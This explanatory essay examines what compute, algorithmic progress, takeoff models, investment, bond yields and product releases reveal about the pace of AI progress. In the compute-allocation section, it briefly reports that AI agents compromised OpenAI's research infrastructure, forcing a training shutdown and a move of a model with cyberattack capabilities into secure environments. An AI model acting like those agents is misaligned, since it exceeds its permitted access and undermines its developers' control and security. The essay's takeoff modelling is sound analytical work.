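Computing power, or compute, has become the favourite input measure of people who track AI from outside, because companies need chips and data centres even if they stop publishing. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. The largest data centres use about as much electricity as a million American homes and take about two years to build, so outsiders can often see new capacity before anyone trains a model on it. Compute also has a better-established link to capability than paper counts do.

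### Scaling laws

When researchers train a series of language models by the same recipe and give each one more compute, the models' errors shrink along a smooth curve. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Its usual form is

L = L₀ + A · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because language is never fully predictable, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the avoidable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Equal steps need equal multiples of compute, which is why people in the field talk about orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

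Lower loss matters to users only if it makes models more useful, so compute also needs to predict useful ability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

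Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. But for the best model of each period, it accounted for 77% of performance at the start and 88% at the end. At least up to early 2025, compute was therefore a good guide to the performance of frontier models but not of models in general.

The frontier figures are probably too high, though. Ho and colleagues point out that companies with more compute also tend to have better methods, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of the other in a statistical comparison. Mertens and colleagues also estimate that, of the two top models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens (fragments of words), which works out at about 8 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4.5 would then have needed about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times as much as the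 largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

### Estimating an undisclosed training run

The simplest way to estimate training compute uses the model's size and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations. This no longer works for most frontier models, because their makers withhold both numbers. Outsiders have to work from the hardware instead:

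training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, is an example of how uncertain the result can be. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which is equivalent to running 100,000 chips for a little over 100 days. At about $2 an hour, the training would have cost $490 million. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips could have done 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations if they had run at full speed the whole time.

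The answer then depends on utilisation. For developers using a chip with the same peak speed, Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If xAI split the chip time equally between the two, Grok 4 would have used between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch's published figure is about 5 × 10²⁶, which would require 57% utilisation, or about 29% if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, even though all of them assume the same number of chip-hours. That number is also uncertain, because Epoch inferred it from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about how far it had scaled up.

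For some models, the only clue to training compute is a statement about cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch labels its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4 "speculative". When even cost information is missing, Epoch may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, according to Stanford HAI. A test of how well compute predicts capability would be circular if it included those inferred estimates.

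A ninefold range in estimated compute, like the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, equals about 16 months of growth at the current rate, so compute estimates cannot show which of two rival models is bigger. They are much better at showing long trends. Compute for the largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and being off by a factor of a few at either end makes little difference to that trend.

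### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with a 90% interval of four to six. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, and companies have made up the rest by spending more.

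The compute used in training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. It has done so partly because runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects this to end at around nine months, because a rival that waited for better chips and methods could start later and still finish with a better model. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and everything else continued as before, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

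The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest frontier developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI puts the worldwide total at 17.1 million, so they had a little over a third. Epoch AI argues that as their share rises, their growth will depend more on total chip production, which would then have to speed up for scaling to continue.

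Compute may give earlier warning of a slowdown than of a takeoff. Chip orders and construction sites show roughly how much capacity will exist in a year or two, and models that need more than that can't be trained until more is built. For example, Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest known site today. Spending on these sites also depends on investors' expectations, so it is an imperfect measure of technical progress.

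The company totals are less certain than the construction plans. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. For the other companies, Epoch combines financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. Google DeepMind's total could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

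### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that achieves the same capability with less compute. Researchers can't count it directly, as they can chips, so they measure capability and compute and attribute any gains that compute doesn't explain to better methods.

Ho and colleagues did this with the scale behind the ECI. They assumed that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

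where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Each generation used one training recipe, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Dividing the second by the first and raising e to that power gives about six. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold every year.

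Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. Most of that uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives a 20-fold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Each generation had only four models, so an estimate of algorithmic progress across the whole industry depends on how a dozen models from one company respond to compute.

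An earlier paper led by Anson Ho had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach. They retrained a small modern model without improvements such as better ways of encoding word order and adjusting the parameters, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the move to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7 times.

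Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained models of different sizes. Compared with the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, the transformer was about eight times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. This advantage grew with scale, as did the gain from a change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, which came with the "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022. By extrapolation, these two changes account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct.

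If this is right, much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from having more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is the baseline. Even if nobody had invented anything after the transformer, models would have become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM because they were getting bigger, but they would have shown no progress relative to an earlier transformer. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, so the results have to be extrapolated a long way. The extrapolation also stops in 2023, before companies began training reasoning models.

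*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) collects four estimates, which appear below with two of the others. The yearly rate for Mertens and colleagues is converted from the 7.5-fold gain they found between early 2023 and late 2024.

| What became cheaper | Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to a given level on many benchmarks | Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
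| Training to a given MMLU-Pro score, using methods common to all developers | Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | not given |
| Running open models at a given score on graduate-level science questions | Tadepalli | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Pretraining language models, 2012 to 2023 | Tadepalli | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training image classifiers | Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | Tadepalli, from Gundlach and colleagues | 1.09-fold | not given |

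Several of these estimates are close to threefold, which is a reasonable working figure. However, they measure different things, and none uses data from inside a frontier company.

### Effective compute and its blind spot

Effective compute is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run today has ten times the effective compute of a 2020 run with the same number of operations.

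Suppose that each year physical compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 12-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) "conservatively" estimates a similar rate of about tenfold a year. If AI systems then begin to do much of the research and algorithmic progress doubles its pace on a logarithmic scale, algorithms make two threefold gains a year instead of one, which makes them nine times as efficient.

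| Illustrative case | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 12-fold a year |
| After algorithmic progress doubles its pace | 4-fold a year | 9-fold a year | 36-fold a year |

Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, and the logarithms of 36 and 12 are 3.58 and 2.48, so overall progress is about 44% faster. But someone counting chips and data centres would see fourfold growth in both years and conclude that nothing had changed. Published estimates of algorithmic progress wouldn't help much either, because threefold and ninefold gains both fall within the range that Ho and colleagues give.

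In this example, doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithmic progress to more than triple its pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold. If physical compute still grew fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of threefold. Steady growth in physical compute therefore reduces the effect of a software acceleration on overall progress, as well as hiding it.

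Training compute figures alone did not reveal a recent acceleration in AI capabilities. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with six for other models, but Epoch fits training compute with a single trend of fivefold annual growth throughout. According to Globaia, METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

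### Davidson's model of takeoff

The best-known attempt to build a theory of takeoff from effective compute is a 2023 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means firms would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it.

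Davidson models AI takeoff in terms of a distance and a speed. The distance is the effective compute gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seems plausible. The speed is the sum of the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar, and spending on the largest training run.

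If AI contributes nothing to research, a simple calculation has effective compute growing by an average of half an order of magnitude a year and takeoff lasting eight years. Modelling the obstacles to human investment more carefully lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Davidson then lets AI automate research, which creates a feedback loop. More effective compute produces a model that can do more of the tasks in software and chip research, which speeds up that research and gives the next training run still more effective compute. Automation in the rest of the economy also provides more money for chips.

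The loop is held back because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because tasks that AI can't yet do become bottlenecks. A laboratory with unlimited programmers still has to wait if only a few people can decide which experiments to run. Even so, automation shortens takeoff from 12 years to about five. When Davidson also varied the uncertain assumptions together, the median fell to about three years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

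Human investment has already increased effective compute faster than Davidson's simple calculation assumed. The calculation had effective compute growing about fivefold a year at first and more slowly later, but physical training compute alone has grown about fivefold a year. At the tenfold annual growth in *From AGI to ASI*, effective compute would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years without any feedback from AI. This strengthens the case for a short takeoff only if the gap is about that size. Nobody has measured it, and Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for its size, from biology and machine learning, is weak. Davidson's model also leaves out training data and the delays between developing a system and deploying it.

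Researchers have since disputed how software and hardware combine. Davidson treats an algorithmic improvement as multiplying the value of every operation, regardless of the size of the training run. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the largest improvements have their full effect only in large training runs. If so, a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing would get less from automated research than Davidson's model predicts, and physical compute would be a better sign of takeoff than the 12-fold and 36-fold example implies.

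Another dispute is over whether a shortage of compute for experiments would limit automated research. Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train finished models, so a million automated researchers might have to wait for the same chips. Tadepalli cites work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu with estimates that range widely. At one extreme, compute and research labour can easily replace each other. At the other, more of either is useless without more of the other, and a software-only takeoff would stall for lack of chips.

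In 2025, Davidson, Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden considered a case where the supply of chips is fixed and AI has automated all AI research. Progress then speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and takeoff by software alone requires this. The number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort is called the "returns to software". Central estimates of it range from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of the threshold of one.

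Tadepalli objects that such models let enough weak researchers replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research each unit of compute yields on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. The tasks left to humans become the bottleneck if AI gains no new capabilities, and as it gains them, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so each unit of compute must yield more research.

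Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by comparing efficiency's growth, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff at frontier companies, about 2.4-fold. The result is 1.07, just above the threshold of one, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability, which Tadepalli derives from METR's time horizons, is 3.45, though its interval also includes values below one. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also omits the compute needed for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle.

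In the model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software takeoff occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. Outsiders can estimate this rate for open models by tracking how much compute they need to reach a fixed score, but the rate for the unreleased models doing research inside the companies matters most.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

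"Training compute" used to mean mostly pretraining. Since late 2024 companies have put far more effort into reinforcement learning, which makes training compute figures harder to interpret. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, by about as much as the frontier normally moves in a year. OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less training compute, at least for a while. Its projected spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total effort than GPT-4.5.

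Some of the gain from reinforcement learning was a one-off. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If reinforcement learning makes up 5% of a company's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 45%. Once it makes up half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A company can therefore progress unusually fast while the new method uses little compute, but must then slow down unless its methods improve or its supply of compute grows much faster. Someone who mistook the fast early progress for a lasting change in the trend would expect takeoff too soon.

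Catching up also takes less compute than leading. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the smallest training run able to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score shrank 50-fold over their two and a half years of data. A company with few chips can therefore match an old frontier model, but doing so is weak evidence that it can build a new one. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

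Training compute also leaves out the compute used for inference, the running of a finished model. Reasoning models improve their answers by working for longer, so the same model can perform better when its user uses more compute on each question. Inference also depends heavily on how fast chips can move data, which a count of operations per second leaves out. Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that compares chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic speed, according to its *Our latest work*.

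### How companies divide their compute

Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not show how the company uses them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving customers and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Outsiders know these allocations only roughly and in retrospect, and a company can change them within days.

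OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives an unusually clear example. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and moved work on the model into more secure research environments.

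In the following week, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra's share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. A meter on the data centre's power supply would therefore have shown almost no sign that OpenAI had sharply cut back work on its most advanced models.

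The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, not all its chips. OpenAI describes the pattern as "consistent with substitution". This caution is reasonable because some of the other projects might have grown anyway. Still, substitution is the more likely explanation, since OpenAI staff reported finding other uses for the restricted compute.

A company could speed up its research just as quietly. If it split its chips equally between customers and research, then moved half of the customers' share to research, it would have 50% more compute for research without buying any chips. Customers might notice tighter usage limits or slower answers, but they couldn't tell whether a research push or a surge in demand was the cause.

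## What do investment and market prices reveal?

Financial data arrive sooner than most evidence about AI, because large technology companies report their spending every quarter and share and bond prices change every trading day. People draw two conclusions from these data. One is that investment causes later capability, because it pays for the chips that train and run models. The other is that investors' beliefs are themselves evidence, since people with money at stake have a reason to find out how good AI will become. The first can be true without the second, because investors could pay for a great deal of useful computing power for mistaken reasons.

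### What capital spending buys

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January, and Amazon and Google expect to spend even more in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

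Capital spending turns into computing power at different speeds. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which can start work soon after delivery if a building is ready. The other 35% went on data centres, and a large one takes about two years to build. Some commitments reach further ahead, such as Meta's leases on a new site in Texas from 2028 and another in Louisiana from 2029, and Google's promise to suppliers of $924 billion in future purchases. Capital spending therefore leads training compute by anything from a few months to about three years.

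A change in spending can still be a misleading sign of demand. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

Some economists also treat the spending as evidence of what companies believe. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and the forecast that this would roughly double in 2026. Firms spending this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the investment implies that they expect very fast growth, though with great uncertainty. But a company might also spend this much because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it expects a poor return. The inference would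 then overstate the company's confidence in AI.

### What investors might know

The executives who approve these budgets know more than the public. Google builds frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, so their managers may learn about new models well before release. But customers are waiting for capacity, and that demand is enough to explain much of the spending without a secret breakthrough.

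Ordinary investors have less access, but market prices have sometimes revealed secrets by combining what many people knew. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen 461% while those of companies producing other candidate metals had barely moved. He correctly concluded that the bomb contained lithium, and the RAND Corporation, where he worked, suppressed his paper. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the story to argue that market prices can reflect more information than any public document. However, the story better supports using prices to infer inputs than capability, because the share prices revealed an ingredient of the bomb but could not have revealed its power. Similarly, suppliers of chips and power equipment know what AI companies are ordering but can't tell from those orders how well the next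 model will perform.

### Interest rates and explosive growth

Chow and colleagues argued in January 2023 that the best place to look for investors' beliefs about AI was long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they also have little reason to save. Either way lenders become scarcer, and interest rates rise. The standard formula is

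r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the values that Chow and colleagues use, the real interest rate is 3% when expected growth is 2%, and 11% when expected growth is 10%. The size of the increase depends on θ, which economists usually put between 0.5 and 5. The same change in expected growth would raise the rate from 2% to 6% if θ is 0.5, and from 5% to 21% if θ is 2. Long-term rates would rise even if the boom were years away. If people expected 15 years of 2% growth followed by 15 years of 10% growth, average growth would be 6%, and a 30-year bond should yield 7% with θ at 1. Each 1% yearly risk of extinction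 also adds about one percentage point to ρ, and so to the interest rate.

Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever exceeded 5%. They put a 2022 forecast by Cotra into a fuller version of the model, with a yearly chance of transformative AI that started at 2% and rose to 4%. In the model, its arrival brought an 85% chance of 30% annual growth and a 15% chance of extinction. The model's 30-year rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. An even chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or the market was badly wrong. The gap remained in March 2026, when Halperin explained why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were absent from interest rates in Mercatus' *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic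 Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found higher real interest rates where people expected faster growth. But applying that pattern to 10% or 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond ordinary experience.

They prefer bonds to shares because the effect of AI on share prices is ambiguous even in theory. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, and a greater risk of extinction lowers share prices. Expecting either faster growth or extinction raises interest rates and so lowers bond prices. But a high interest rate would not show which of the two investors expected.

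### Objections to the argument

Several readers of the original post doubted that bond traders had any view on transformative AI. One argued that prices reflect only what traders have thought about, so they carry no information on this question if hardly anyone with money has considered it. Chow and colleagues reply that traders have an incentive to consider it. They estimate that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, people could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds, so somebody should have noticed the opportunity.

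The readers also disagreed about Covid-19 as a precedent. American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some of the readers had started stocking up on supplies. Another reader defended the market by pointing out that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases. Even if that defence is right, investors waited for public confirmation. If they did the same with AI, interest rates would rise only after takeoff was visible in other ways.

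Someone who expects a boom may also be unable to profit from it. A bet against a 20-year bond loses about 20% if interest rates fall by one percentage point, and the bettor might have to bear such losses for years before being proved right. A trader who worked at Jane Street, a large trading firm, or knew it well, commented that nobody there makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money. And if AI kills everyone suddenly, the bet never pays off. Chow and colleagues answer that people who expect transformative AI soon can borrow and spend now, which benefits them even if the market never corrects. That is sound advice for an individual, but such people would have to borrow enormous sums to move the interest rate.

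Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty because it can reverse the prediction. People who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution. If growth varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped way, on a logarithmic scale, the formula becomes

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

where V is the variance of growth. With θ at 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% adds eight points to the interest rate. To cancel that, V would have to rise by 0.16, which means a standard deviation of 40 percentage points a year if growth was previously certain. With θ at 2, it would take 28 points. The economy as a whole would have to become extraordinarily unpredictable.

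Individuals face more risk than the economy as a whole. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may become poorer. Chow and colleagues had already responded to an objection about inequality, arguing that asset prices roughly reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on prices, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefiting nearly everyone. Which side is right depends on who buys government bonds at the margin, which the simple formula does not determine.

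Rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite an argument Stephen Miran made as a Federal Reserve governor, that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pulling the underlying real rate down. The US 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. That rise was two-thirds as large as the effect their model attributes to Cotra's forecast.

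### Bond yields around model releases

One way to separate the effect of AI from these other influences is to look at how markets react to AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, updated July 2026) tracks US government bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which are real interest rates, fell too. The simple formula predicts that good news about growth would raise them.

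To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. After correcting for the many bonds they examined, they calculated that a pattern as strong as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30. A second test, which shifted the yields in time against the release dates, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is therefore moderate. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily, which makes it hard to separate one model's effect from another's.

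The pattern was clearer when Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, where the corrected probabilities in the random-date test were 0.7% and 4%. The direction of the result stayed the same when they left out any three releases or looked at each year separately.

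In the simplest economic model, these falls could mean that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points across all 30 releases. That is most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume for a world without transformative AI, and it seems unlikely that good models made investors so pessimistic. The falls could also mean that each release cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. This cannot be the whole explanation either. Ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected bonds at long maturities, but a change in the probability of extinction alone should not affect their relative price, because extinction would make both worthless.

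Other explanations, including Maresca's model, are consistent with investors being optimistic about growth. Ricardo Caballero has proposed that AI makes wealthy people richer, and that they save much of the gain, which pushes interest rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this idea, because the cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

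Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, but rose around releases of open ones. This would fit the explanations that depend on who profits from AI, because people can run an open model without paying its maker.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and the timing of the falls supports them. But their study also makes interest rates harder to use to track AI progress. Economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower rates, so the level of rates can't show how much progress investors expect. The reaction also began only 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when some outside testers already had access, so it gives little warning.

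The same study found almost no reaction in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Investors may already have expected the releases, or the effects on profits and interest rates may have cancelled each other out.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, reached a record on 6 October 2026. A month later it was more than 10% lower (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). That autumn, OpenAI settled the matrix-multiplication exponent, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR reported that time horizons were still rising quickly. METR's trend covers a longer period than the sell-off, but anyone who measured AI capability by share prices in early November would have concluded that AI was faltering.

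Investors' first worry was financing. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes the strain on "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power and need to raise large sums to build it. American interest rates had risen in late summer. By 5 November both companies had lost half or more of their value since the October record, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was the highest ever.

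Investors also worried about the returns on AI spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% on 29 October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that investors were alarmed by slower growth in Google's search business and feared that AI was taking its customers. If they were right, better AI helped lower the share price of a company that builds it. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

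The midterm elections on 3 November then made things worse. Voters rejected data centres, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, and investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in building could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that America expected to add in 2028.

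The pattern of losses fits this explanation, although journalists' explanations for market falls are often guesswork. The companies that depended most on new data centres lost the most. During trading on 5 November, Nvidia fell 9%, its rival AMD 15% and CoreWeave 12%, while Alphabet, which owns a frontier model, fell only 2%. Makers of power equipment fell as well. Doubts about the models could also have hurt chip makers, but none of the investors and analysts Reuters quoted mentioned a disappointing model.

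The sell-off was therefore poor evidence about what AI could do that autumn, but may have been better evidence about how much computing power companies will have in 2028. Investors' moods could affect the supply of computing power more in future. The four big spenders had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and if they keep increasing their investment they will have to borrow more. A loss of confidence among lenders would then delay data centres and the models that companies planned to train there, even if existing models were still improving quickly.

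## What do product releases, revenue and economic growth reveal?

Customers pay for what AI does now, so deployment is a check on share prices, which reflect what investors think AI will do later. It is also a check on test scores. A developer can train a model towards a famous benchmark, but a firm that keeps renewing an expensive subscription has probably found the model useful for its own work. This evidence comes late, though, because customers need time to notice a better model, buy it and change how they work.

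### Releases

Product launches respond to AI progress before revenue or economic growth does. A launch is evidence that the developer considers a model reliable and safe enough to sell and can afford to run it for many people, which a test score doesn't show. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. He wrote that it "feels like an acceleration".

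Launches per year don't reliably track progress, because companies choose their launch dates. Suppose two companies' models both improve by 15 ECI points a year. If one company releases two models a year and the other releases six, each release improves on the last by 7.5 points at the first company and 2.5 at the second. The second company launches three times as often, although both are progressing at the same rate. Companies also hurry launches to answer a rival, delay them for safety tests or lack of chips, and sometimes decide not to release a model. Improvement per month is a more useful measure, but it again requires benchmarks.

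### Usage

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The two surveys are compatible because large firms employ many more people than small ones, and people can use a chatbot at work without their employer having adopted AI.

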